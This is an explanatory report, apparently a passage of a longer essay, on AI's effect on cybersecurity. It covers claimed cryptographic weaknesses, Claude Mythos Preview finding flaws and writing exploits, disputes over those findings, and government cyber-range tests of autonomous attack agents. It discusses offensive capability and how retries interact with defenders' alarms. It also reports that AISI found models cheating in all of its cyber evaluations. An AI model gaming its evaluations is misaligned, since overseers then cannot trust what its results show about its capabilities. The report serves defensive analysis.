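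The Cryptography Incident Review Group, an outside panel of 21 researchers, some of whom had seen drafts of the work, agreed that the attack falls far short of breaking either standard. Even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would not be enough to break the standards' smallest versions, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. Anthropic also released its main claims in Lean 4, a language in which a computer can check a proof step by step. But nobody can test the attack itself, because the machine it needs doesn't exist. The panel expects improvements soon and, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, left open whether they could ever endanger the real standards. NIST (2026) has also assessed the results and remains confident in its post-quantum standards.

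A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the NSA's warning was about something else, in a story the Hindustan Times reprinted as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. In a joint statement with the White House cyber office and the US cybersecurity agency, the NSA confirmed that the discoveries affect "some cryptography currently in use" but judged that they pose no "immediate and widespread threat". The statement names no algorithm, method or company. The blogger thezvi credits both OpenAI and Anthropic in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, but the official declined to say who was involved.

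*What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) gives the most careful guess about what is affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, thinks 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". The NSA's technical advice tells operators to look for algorithms missing from its approved lists. The missing algorithms include the 256-bit curves, among them P-256, which much of the internet uses. The advice also accepts RSA and a larger curve, P-384, as stopgaps. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would be a significant threat only alongside big progress in building quantum computers, and the NSA mentioned none.

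P-256's absence from the approved lists can't show by itself that anything changed in 2026. One of those lists dates from 2015 and already left it out, as Wang (2026) points out in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* A better clue in Valsorda's argument is that the NSA is now willing to accept a mixture of old and post-quantum methods, against its own earlier advice, apparently because that mixture is the quickest to install.

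People who claim some inside knowledge disagree about RSA. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, says he was briefed, and *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his advice to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Wang cites the Financial Times for the claim that RSA is safe from this discovery. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, does not know the details but understands that there was a substantial advance, using ordinary computers, against at least one widely deployed public-key system. Its engineers assume that a well-funded state might now be able to attack a few valuable targets.

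*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Bruce Schneier has heard from a source he considers reliable that the elliptic curve P-256 is "broken". Cryptographers call a cipher broken if any attack beats its claimed security, even an attack that would take a trillion years. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, quoted in Cybernews' *No longer a drill*, replies that broken 256-bit curves remain a hypothesis. British officials have confirmed that there is an undisclosed discovery but see no immediate threat.

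No independent cryptographer has publicly checked the undisclosed work, because no paper is available. The government, "in consultation with" the companies that made the discoveries, says the work poses no immediate and widespread threat. NIST's expression of confidence doesn't settle whether that is true because, as Soghoian notes, it appears to cover only the lattice papers, and NIST is separately reviewing whether the older standards are still adequate.

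Intelligence doesn't help an AI guess a random secret or break a properly used one-time pad. People who doubted that a clever machine could break into anything often made the same argument about encryption in general, but for public-key encryption it was only ever a well-tested belief. Three US agencies now accept that AI companies have found something that weakens part of public-key encryption. Nothing public suggests that AI can break all encryption. AES is not among the systems under suspicion, though Anthropic said in July that its Mythos Preview model had improved an attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that this did not affect systems in use.

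Even an expensive attack on a cipher could do a good deal of harm, because a spy who has recorded encrypted traffic can work on it for months without the target noticing. Switching to a better cipher protects later messages but not the recordings. Firefox already uses post-quantum methods for 52% of the secure connections it starts, and Mozilla plans to prefer P-384 over the 256-bit curves for websites that don't support those methods. US agencies had until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on encryption keys, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, and NIST now wants organisations to move faster than they had planned.

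### Going round the encryption

Most attackers don't need new mathematics to get around encryption. A message has to be readable when someone writes or reads it, so an intruder who controls the sender's or recipient's phone can see it without breaking the cipher. The keys also have to be stored somewhere, and an intruder who copies them can decrypt everything they protect.

The program that does the encrypting may also have a flaw. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, then the most popular encryption library. It let attackers read a server's memory, sometimes including its keys and passwords, without breaking the cipher's mathematics. Soghoian recalls that the documents Edward Snowden leaked from the NSA likewise described hacking, the collection of unencrypted traffic, and backdoors in equipment and standards, but very little codebreaking. He adds that codebreaking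 successes would be among the agency's best-kept secrets, so their absence from the leak is weak evidence that it had none.

Ransomware gangs depend on strong encryption. Victims like the British Library would not have to rebuild their servers if they could work out the gang's key.

A mathematical proof can rule out bugs like Heartbleed. Firefox uses formally verified versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which gives high assurance that the code implements the algorithms correctly. The verification doesn't show that the algorithms themselves are hard to break.

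### Software with a proof

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues described a computer-checked proof that the kernel's code does only what a precise specification allows. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel has no buffer overflows, the kind of flaw Slammer used, so no attacker can find one, however clever. Later proofs showed that the kernel stops programs from reading or changing data without permission.

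The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. During the work, the team found 144 bugs that ordinary testing had missed.

The US military research agency DARPA tested the approach on real vehicles in a programme called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems). One was Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Kevin Hartnett described the trial in *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed*, a 2016 article for Quanta Magazine. At the start, a red team (specialists hired to attack the system) easily took over the helicopter's computer. Engineers then rebuilt key parts of its software using seL4 and other verified components. In 2015 the red team got six weeks and more access than a real enemy could expect. They were even given control of a part of the system that ran less important functions, such as the camera, but could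 not get from there to the flight controls.

The exercise was a fair test of separation because the attackers began inside the system, and they still failed. Much of the helicopter's software had no proof, but it didn't need one as long as the kernel kept it away from the controls. However, one team's failure over six weeks is much weaker evidence than the proof, and the proof covers only what was written into it.

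One assumption behind the proofs about the seL4 kernel is that the processor behaves as described. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks on most modern processors. To save time, a processor starts on instructions before it knows whether the program will need them, and throws away the results if it doesn't. An attacker can arrange for this early work to touch secret data, which leaves a trace in the processor's fast memory even after the results are thrown away. The attacker can then recover the data by timing how long later operations take. The seL4 team had made clear that the proofs do not cover timing, so Spectre did not contradict any theorem, but it could still leak information between programs that the kernel was supposed to keep apart.

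The specification can also be too weak. A verified log-in program would admit anyone who entered a valid password, and the gang that attacked the British Library probably had one. A proof also doesn't cover the people who choose the settings or decide to leave out a second check.

Verified programs are mostly small, because proofs get harder to write as code grows. The Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, has tens of millions of lines, compared with seL4's 8,700, and nobody has proved all of it correct. No proof rules out exploitable flaws in software like that, and AI models have become very good at finding them.

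## Claude Mythos Preview: finding flaws and writing exploits

In August 2016 DARPA, the agency behind the helicopter trial, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven computer systems, working without human help, had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, attack their rivals' copies and repair their own. The winner, Mayhem, then entered a contest against human hacking teams and finished last. Its win was also weak evidence that it could hack real software, because DARPA had the programs written for the event and ran them on a very simplified operating system.

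On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that the company said could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release it to the public. Under the name Project Glasswing, it gave access to a group of companies and open-source developers so they could fix their software before others had an equally capable model.

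*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the main account of the tests. The team all work for Anthropic. They could describe only a few of their findings because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. For some of the other findings, they published digital fingerprints of their reports. These will prove that Anthropic had the reports in April, but not that the reports are correct.

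### How the search works

The team put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a paragraph that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model read the code, guessed where a mistake might be, ran the program to test the guess, and tried again. At the end, it reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a bug, with instructions for reproducing it.

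Many copies of the model given the same task would keep finding the same bug, so the team had each copy work on a different file. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain a vulnerability. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that handles raw data from the internet or checks passwords might get a 5. The copies started with the highest-rated files. At the end, another copy read each bug report and judged whether the problem was real and important enough to pass on.

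The model gets very clear feedback in this work, and Schneier had predicted that such feedback would make loopholes easy for an AI to find. Most of the bugs involve memory, like the buffer overflow that Slammer used. A standard testing tool reports an error whenever a program accesses memory it shouldn't, so the model can check a suspected bug within seconds. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 112 such bugs in Firefox, and all of them were real.

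A log-in page that admits the wrong person doesn't set off any such alarm, because the program is running as written. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview also found many mistakes of this kind, including ways to log in without a password, but that they can't check them nearly as well.

### A 27-year-old flaw

OpenBSD is an operating system with a reputation for security, and many firewalls run on it. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which pieces have arrived so that the sender can resend the missing ones. OpenBSD's code for handling these reports had two mistakes. One was a missing check, which did no harm in normal use. The other could crash the machine, but only if a number met two conditions that seemed to contradict each other. Because the check was missing, an attacker could send a number that met both.

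A careful reviewer could have noticed either mistake and sensibly moved on. Mythos Preview found that together they would let an attacker remotely crash an OpenBSD machine as often as they liked, but not read its files or take it over. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed the flaw.

The team ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, and those runs also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but that is a poor estimate of what such a discovery costs, because nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed. Still, $20,000 is not much money for a criminal gang.

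The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many video services use. Researchers had missed it, though they had long tested FFmpeg by feeding it millions of randomly generated files and watching for crashes. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000. Here too the flaw's age was more impressive than its severity, because Carlini and colleagues think it would be difficult to turn into a working attack.

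### From a flaw to an exploit

The biggest change from earlier models was in writing exploits. One test used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox and that Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 had written a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, and got partway 29 more times. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, which keeps a malicious web page away from the rest of the computer, so none of the exploits would have taken over a normal user's laptop without further work.

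A broader test covered about a thousand open-source projects, with one run at each of roughly 7,000 places where data enters a program. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds and took full control of the program in ten cases. That is only about one run in 700, though an attacker who could afford more runs would presumably take control in more cases. Opus 4.6 never took full control.

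The team also gave the model a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, all already patched. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. These exploits perform privilege escalation, so they are useful only to someone who already has access to the machine. The team describes two of them in detail. One took half a day and cost under $1,000, and the other took just under a day and cost under $2,000. Each would historically have taken a skilled person days or weeks. The model may have relied partly on memory, since it sometimes referred to published solutions. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, because the model wrote equally complicated exploits for flaws that nobody had known about.

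The exploit most like a hack in a film used a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The flaw lets anyone on the internet take complete control of a server that runs a certain file-sharing service. Mythos Preview found it and wrote the exploit in several hours, with no human help beyond the initial request. The exploit was easier to write because the usual protections against this kind of mistake happened not to cover that code.

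The model did much worse where those protections were in place. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, it found many flaws an attacker could trigger over a network, but it couldn't turn any of them into a working remote attack. It built nearly a dozen local exploits by combining two, three or four flaws. It also found a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' machines separate, but couldn't exploit it.

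Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that make an attack impossible from those that only make it tedious. The second kind has worked fairly well against people, who get bored and have limited time, but it works less well against a model, because an attacker can run a thousand copies of it overnight.

Anthropic says it didn't train the model specifically to find flaws or write exploits, and that the ability came with general improvements in programming and reasoning. Other companies are working on the same improvements. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. The UK's AI Security Institute has used simulated networks to test whether a model can also carry out the rest of an intrusion.

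### How many of the findings hold up

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities in more than a thousand open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (91%) were real, but only 1,094 (62%) were high or critical. In April, Anthropic had reported that its reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases, which now looks optimistic.

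By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 suspected vulnerabilities on its public dashboard, which covers all Claude models. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. The confirmed count includes bugs that others had already reported and bugs that the program's maintainers (the people who look after its code) are unlikely to fix because hardly anyone could ever trigger them.

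Maintainers have judged the findings more harshly than the reviewers did. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, September 2026) compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' in Anthropic's published ledger. Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. The ledger listed 202 findings as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, but the dashboard showed 421 patches. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, but anyone can repeat his count.

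The best-documented case is curl, a data transfer tool built into a huge number of other products. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, by curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg (2026), reports that Mythos Preview claimed to have found five vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team judged that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort later found 18 more, all of medium or low severity. One of them had been in the code for 25 years, so Mythos Preview had apparently missed it.

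Curl later joined a free scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. On 5 November the service sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg still thinks the reports were high quality, because 41 of the 45 pointed to something worth fixing, but he says they are "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. Curl had also recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability.

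Curl is probably an unusually hard target, because so many people have already searched it for flaws. Mozilla, by contrast, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. This is stronger evidence than a count of suspected flaws, because Mozilla's engineers thought these problems were worth fixing.

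Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, is glad that the model is finding so many vulnerabilities but thinks there is "something fishy" about the data. He objects that Anthropic won't release the details. He also says it is untrue that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The main evidence for that view comes from one of Anthropic's competitors.

### AISLE's objection

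AISLE is a security company with its own AI system for finding and fixing flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, cut out the code containing the flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight found the FreeBSD flaw, including the smallest, which costs 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Only OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole OpenBSD flaw, though another model came close. Fort concludes that the system around the model, which chooses where to look and checks the results, matters most, and that using many adequate models to search all the code would work better than using one brilliant model on parts chosen by guesswork.

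AISLE benefits from this conclusion because it sells such a system and doesn't own a frontier model. Its marketing page *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* cites the same test as a selling point. Anthropic benefits from the opposite conclusion.

One objection is that Fort's models had much less to search. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos* compared their task to looking for a needle among two pieces of straw instead of in a haystack. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* adds that the models also got hints about what to look for. Fort himself described his results as an upper limit on what these models would achieve if they had to search a whole program alone.

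Pointing the models to the right function (a small, self-contained piece of a program) removed most of the difficulty of finding the FreeBSD flaw, but not the OpenBSD one. The FreeBSD mistake is simple once someone looks at the right function, but for 17 years everyone could assume that somebody else had checked it. With OpenBSD, seven of the eight models couldn't put the whole flaw together even when they had the right function and a hint.

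A model that searches a whole program also has to recognise sound code, and the small models did badly at this. Fort gave seven of them the FreeBSD function with the mistake fixed, and they wrongly reported a vulnerability in 13 of 19 runs. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time, but it had failed an easier test on a different piece of code.

False alarms matter because nearly all code is sound. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, and one has a serious flaw. A model that wrongly flags 1% of the sound functions will produce about 100 false alarms along with the real one. If it were wrong as often as the small models were on the repaired function, it would produce nearly 7,000. That function was harder to judge than most because it looks almost exactly like the broken version, but even 100 false alarms would take a lot of work to check.

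Fort answers that the surrounding system should catch these errors, and this argument is stronger than his experiment. Anthropic's set-up also points each copy of the model at one file, then checks its claims by running the program. Cheap models might do well with the same help, but Fort's models had no tools and ran nothing, so he didn't test this. A proper comparison would run both kinds of model over the same complete programs, with the same tools and budget, and count real flaws and false alarms.

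AISLE has better evidence than the experiment. Since mid-2025, its full system has found 15 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, the encryption library that had the Heartbleed bug, including all 12 fixed in one security release. According to VulnCheck, AISLE found and repaired one OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it. In a comment under *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, Fort asked readers not to confuse this record with "toy experiments with tiny models". The record shows that finding serious flaws in well-tested software doesn't require Mythos Preview. But AISLE uses a range of models, including some of Anthropic's, so its record isn't evidence that tiny models are enough.

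Fort gives Mythos Preview more credit for writing exploits than for finding flaws. When he described the main practical obstacle in the FreeBSD attack to the small models, none of them found Mythos Preview's solution, though several suggested others, which he did not test. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* also leaves open the possibility that the model has an edge in building working exploits. Attackers need that skill, but defenders can often do without it, because a flaw is worth fixing whether or not anyone has exploited it.

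### The race after discovery

Finding a flaw makes users safer only after the maintainers have heard about it and written and released a patch, and the users have installed it. By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner. An attacker who finds the same flaw independently can start using it immediately.

Anthropic's own figures show where the delay is. The security mailing list run by Openwall (2026) preserves the dashboard's numbers from May, which allows a comparison with November:

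| Vulnerabilities in open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share that maintainers had patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Most of the 37,966 suspected flaws had not reached a maintainer, because people have to check them first and Anthropic's outside firms can check them only so quickly. Garrity found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

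In May, Anthropic said that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. That is hard to reconcile with a patch rate of 12% in November, unless the average counts only bugs that were patched. Anthropic also misses some repairs that maintainers don't announce. The patch rate is probably also low because maintainers, many of them volunteers, have more urgent things to do than fix a flaw nobody will ever trigger, and some have asked Anthropic to slow down.

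Companies that repair their own code are quicker because they don't have to persuade an outsider that the problem is real. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security product used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

A patch also helps attackers, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Anyone who has not installed the patch is then in more danger than before it came out. Attackers were getting faster at this before AI models could help much. Mandiant estimated that the average time from patch to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Mythos Preview's Linux exploits, which took a day or less, started from this kind of public information. Criminals have begun to automate the same work, and Google has found a server where AI models did it without a person involved.

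Owners are much slower to install fixes, as Slammer's victims were. Carlini and colleagues advise companies to turn on automatic updates wherever they can and to treat security fixes as urgent. Security experts have said the same for decades, but there is now a new reason: waiting a week to fix an obscure flaw is no longer as safe as it was when few people had the skill and patience to exploit it.

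But an exploit written quickly may not work. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, released patches for two flaws. Hundreds of supposed exploits soon appeared online, and none worked. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* quotes Google's complaint about a flood of "LLM-generated exploits that are claimed to work but don't" (an LLM is a large language model). Security teams had to check each one, because ignoring a real one could have been disastrous. Anthropic's team let the model run its attempt and try again when it failed, which most people who ask a model for an exploit evidently don't do.

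Google's broader figures suggest that the real danger has grown too. According to the same article, the number of disclosed vulnerabilities and the number of exploits both nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Attackers used 22 zero-days in August, up from an average of eight a month in 2025.

AI may not explain the whole increase, because counts of disclosed flaws go up whenever more people look for them, including defenders. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, examined reports from 21 major software makers and projects to avoid counting junk. It thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains part of the rise in disclosures, but warns that there may be other causes. Google's zero-day count depends less on how many people are looking for flaws, because it records attacks, not reports. But the figure of 22 covers a single month, and investigators may also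 have become better at noticing such attacks.

AI has sped up finding flaws and writing exploits, at least for Anthropic's researchers, who say that Mythos Preview took hours to write exploits that would have taken experts weeks. It has sped up writing patches much less. Stenberg found a few of the suggested patches for curl almost perfect, but more often somebody had to read an overlong report and write the fix by hand. When he published his account, 11 of the bugs had still not been fixed.

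The remaining steps depend on people. A maintainer has to decide whether a problem matters and make sure the repair doesn't break anything for the program's users. Those users then have to install the repair, and a company may put that off because it can't restart its servers during working hours. Attackers skip nearly all of this. They don't have to convince a maintainer or worry about breaking things, and they need only one exploit that works on the machine they're targeting.

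Anthropic expects defenders to win in the end, because they can search new code for flaws before releasing it. That won't help with software that is already installed and no longer maintained. Carlini and colleagues advise companies to decide now what they will do when someone finds a critical flaw in an unsupported product from a company they bought years ago.

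## The UK's simulated company network: completing a long attack

A working exploit usually gets an attacker onto one machine. At the British Library, Rhysida then spent about two days inside the network before the large transfer of data. A model that writes good exploits could still get lost at that stage. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, measures this with The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company's network. The attacker has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database.

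### Thirty-two steps

The network has about 20 machines divided among four separate sections, called subnets. The attack takes 32 steps in nine stages. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent has to explore the network, exploit flaws, steal credentials, move from machine to machine and reverse-engineer software (work out what a program does without its source code). AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

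The agent starts with access to the network, so the range leaves out the phishing or password-guessing that begins many real intrusions. It has a standard set of security tools and chooses each action after reading the result of the last one. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens. When the record of past actions gets too long for the model, the surrounding software condenses it.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model stole the data in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, which means the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

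A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 3. With only ten attempts each, luck could explain the difference. But the newer Mythos Preview also finished 3 of 10 attempts on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before.

Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial plant. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck among the plant's ordinary computers, so its failure was little evidence either way about its skill with industrial equipment. The May result is better evidence, but the simulated plant is still very different from the target of Stuxnet, whose makers had to learn the improvised layout of one secret plant.

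Open-weight models are some months behind the frontier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2, the best one it had tested, got about as far in The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out less than seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the skill for that step or has lost track of the overall attack.

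A full-length attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, which did not get as far. An attacker could buy about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.6. Those attempts would be good value if failures were random, but worth very little if they all got stuck in the same place.

These scores could be too low or too high. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so AISI expects it would do better with a higher limit. But AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to a July post on its blog, so some completed attacks may have involved cheating.

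### The arithmetic of retries and alarms

Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and one failure ends the attack. Its chance of completing 32 steps in a row is

0.95^32 ≈ 0.19

or 19%. Now give it one retry at each step. A step then fails only if both tries fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of the time, so the chance of finishing is

0.9975^32 ≈ 0.92

Finally, give it unlimited retries, but suppose that each failure has a one-in-five chance of alerting a defender, who ends the attack. On any one try, the agent succeeds with probability 0.95 and gets caught with probability 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The remaining 4% of the time nothing happens and it tries again. It therefore gets through a step with probability 0.95/(0.95 + 0.01), or about 0.99, and through the whole attack with probability

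(0.95/0.96)^32 ≈ 0.72

The same sums for a weaker and a stronger agent give these chances of finishing:

| Success per try | No retries | One retry per step | Unlimited retries, no defender | Unlimited retries, one failure in five raises the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 27% | 100% | 21% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | 100% | 72% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% | 100% | 94% |

Recovering from mistakes can matter more than avoiding them. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time and gets one retry does better than one that succeeds 99% of the time and gets no retries. Without a defender, all three agents finish if they have enough time and tokens, so an undefended range makes a clumsy attacker look nearly as good as a careful one. When failures can raise an alarm, the clumsy agent finishes about a fifth of the time, while the careful one nearly always finishes.

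The sums assume that all steps are equally hard and that every try is independent. In practice, retries often help less than the sums imply, because an agent that has misunderstood a program will probably misunderstand it again. The sums also overstate the defenders' chances by assuming that an alert ends the attack. The British Library and Capita both received alerts, and the attacks on them continued.

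The arithmetic also helps explain why progress has looked so fast. Without retries, an agent that fails 5% of its steps has about an 80% chance of completing four in a row. If it halves its failure rate, it can complete almost nine with the same chance of success. AISI measures the length of a task by how long it would take an expert. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin. However, the tasks were self-contained exercises rather than whole networks, and only six would take an expert eight hours or more.

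### Where agents go wrong

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, listed typical failures in long attacks. Agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were in the attack, and could not recover from simple errors without human help. The newest models have overcome the last two problems at least some of the time, since completing 32 dependent steps requires keeping track of them and correcting mistakes. Irrelevant commands matter less in The Last Ones, where they only waste tokens. But even the better version of Mythos Preview failed four times out of ten.

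In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) looked at these failures in more detail, though on single machines. They built 300 servers, each with one vulnerable program and either one or three safe ones, and gave 19 models only a server's address. A model had to take control of the server within a limit such as 40 minutes or 40 steps. Success rates ranged from 10.7% to 69.3%, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview first and Claude Opus 4.5 close behind. Models that did better on a general ability test also tended to break into more servers.

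None of the 19 models came out after December 2025, so the results don't cover Mythos Preview or its rivals. The scoring was also generous, because a server counted as taken if any of three attempts worked.

All the vulnerabilities were publicly known, and the agents had Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made exploits. The agents mostly had to identify the vulnerable program and choose the right exploit for it, which is much easier than writing one. Gemini 3 Pro Preview even exploited a flaw disclosed after the model's training data ended, because Metasploit had an exploit for it.

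Luo and colleagues blame 46% of the failures on inadequate tools. For example, Metasploit had no exploit for some of the flaws, and the agents did not write their own. They attribute another 42% to agents using the tools badly. Agents searched only part of a server and assumed they had seen everything, or chose the wrong exploit and kept adjusting its settings instead of trying another. Some kept attacking a safe program until they ran out of time. Retries would help such an agent much less than the arithmetic suggests.

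Agents could also correct themselves. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from July 2025, tried the wrong program several times before moving on to the right one. It then switched to a different exploit when the first kept failing, fixed a clash in its settings and got in. These were the kind of simple errors the International AI Safety Report said agents could not recover from alone.

### From the first machine to the third

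Taking over one server doesn't show that an agent can use it to reach the next. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this on RangeBench, a set of 1,148 simulated networks that AI agents built from known vulnerabilities. Each network has three layers, each with one vulnerable machine, and the attacker can reach a deeper layer only through a machine it has already taken over. The team gave each of four models one attempt at every network, with a one-hour limit.

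Kimi K3, an open-weight model, did best. It reached the end of the attack in 55.7% of attempts when the team told it which programs to attack, which known vulnerabilities they had, and any passwords it needed. When it got only the first machine's address and the goal, it succeeded in 15.4% of attempts. Adding a map of the network raised that only to 20.1%. Finding the weak points was much harder for the agents than finding a route between them.

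A bigger network made less difference. Kimi K3's success fell from 60.8% to 50.2% when the number of visible machines rose from about 7 to about 50. It also needed 70% more actions because it spent so much effort on irrelevant machines. In a defended network, each of those extra actions could have been noticed.

RangeBench also gives a rough check on the independence assumption. With full information, Kimi K3 took the first machine in 73.8% of attempts, the first two in 64.2%, and all three in 55.7%. Assuming an independent 73.8% chance at each machine would have predicted only 40% for all three. The actual rate was higher because attempts that took one machine went on to take the next about 87% of the time. The attempts that got past the first machine were probably disproportionately on easier networks, or were ones in which the agent was working well from the start.

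OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna came last, finishing 23.5% of attempts, but it gave up sooner, and refusals counted as failures. The ranking is a poor guide to which company leads, because AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that Kimi K3 trails the leading closed models from the US. RangeBench also leaves out more than a third of the candidate networks, because its builders' own agent could not complete them with instructions. Some of those were probably impossible, but others may just have been hard, so the success rates could be too high.

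### Ten professionals and a live network

Simulated networks contain only the flaws their designers put there, along with a route to the goal. A real network may have no such route, or several that nobody planned. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study, tested people and AI agents on a university's computer science network with about 8,000 machines in use. Ten professional security testers received $2,000 each and had up to ten hours to find vulnerabilities, starting with a student's level of access.

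The team had also built its own agent, ARTEMIS. A supervising model divides the work among other copies, and a checking module tries to confirm each finding before submitting it. Lin and colleagues ran two versions, using different models, and compared their first ten hours with the professionals' results. They scored every finding for technical difficulty and how much damage it could do.

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall with 95 points, between professionals who scored 111 and 90. Nine of its 11 findings were valid, whereas most of the professionals made no false reports. The other version, which used only GPT-5, beat five of the ten people, but barely half of its findings were valid. In OpenAI's standard coding agent, GPT-5 stopped within 20 minutes and beat only two people. The software around a model clearly affects how long it keeps working.

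The paper's summary compares ARTEMIS at $18 an hour with a professional at $60, but the $18 version was the weaker one. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, so it was barely cheaper than the professional.

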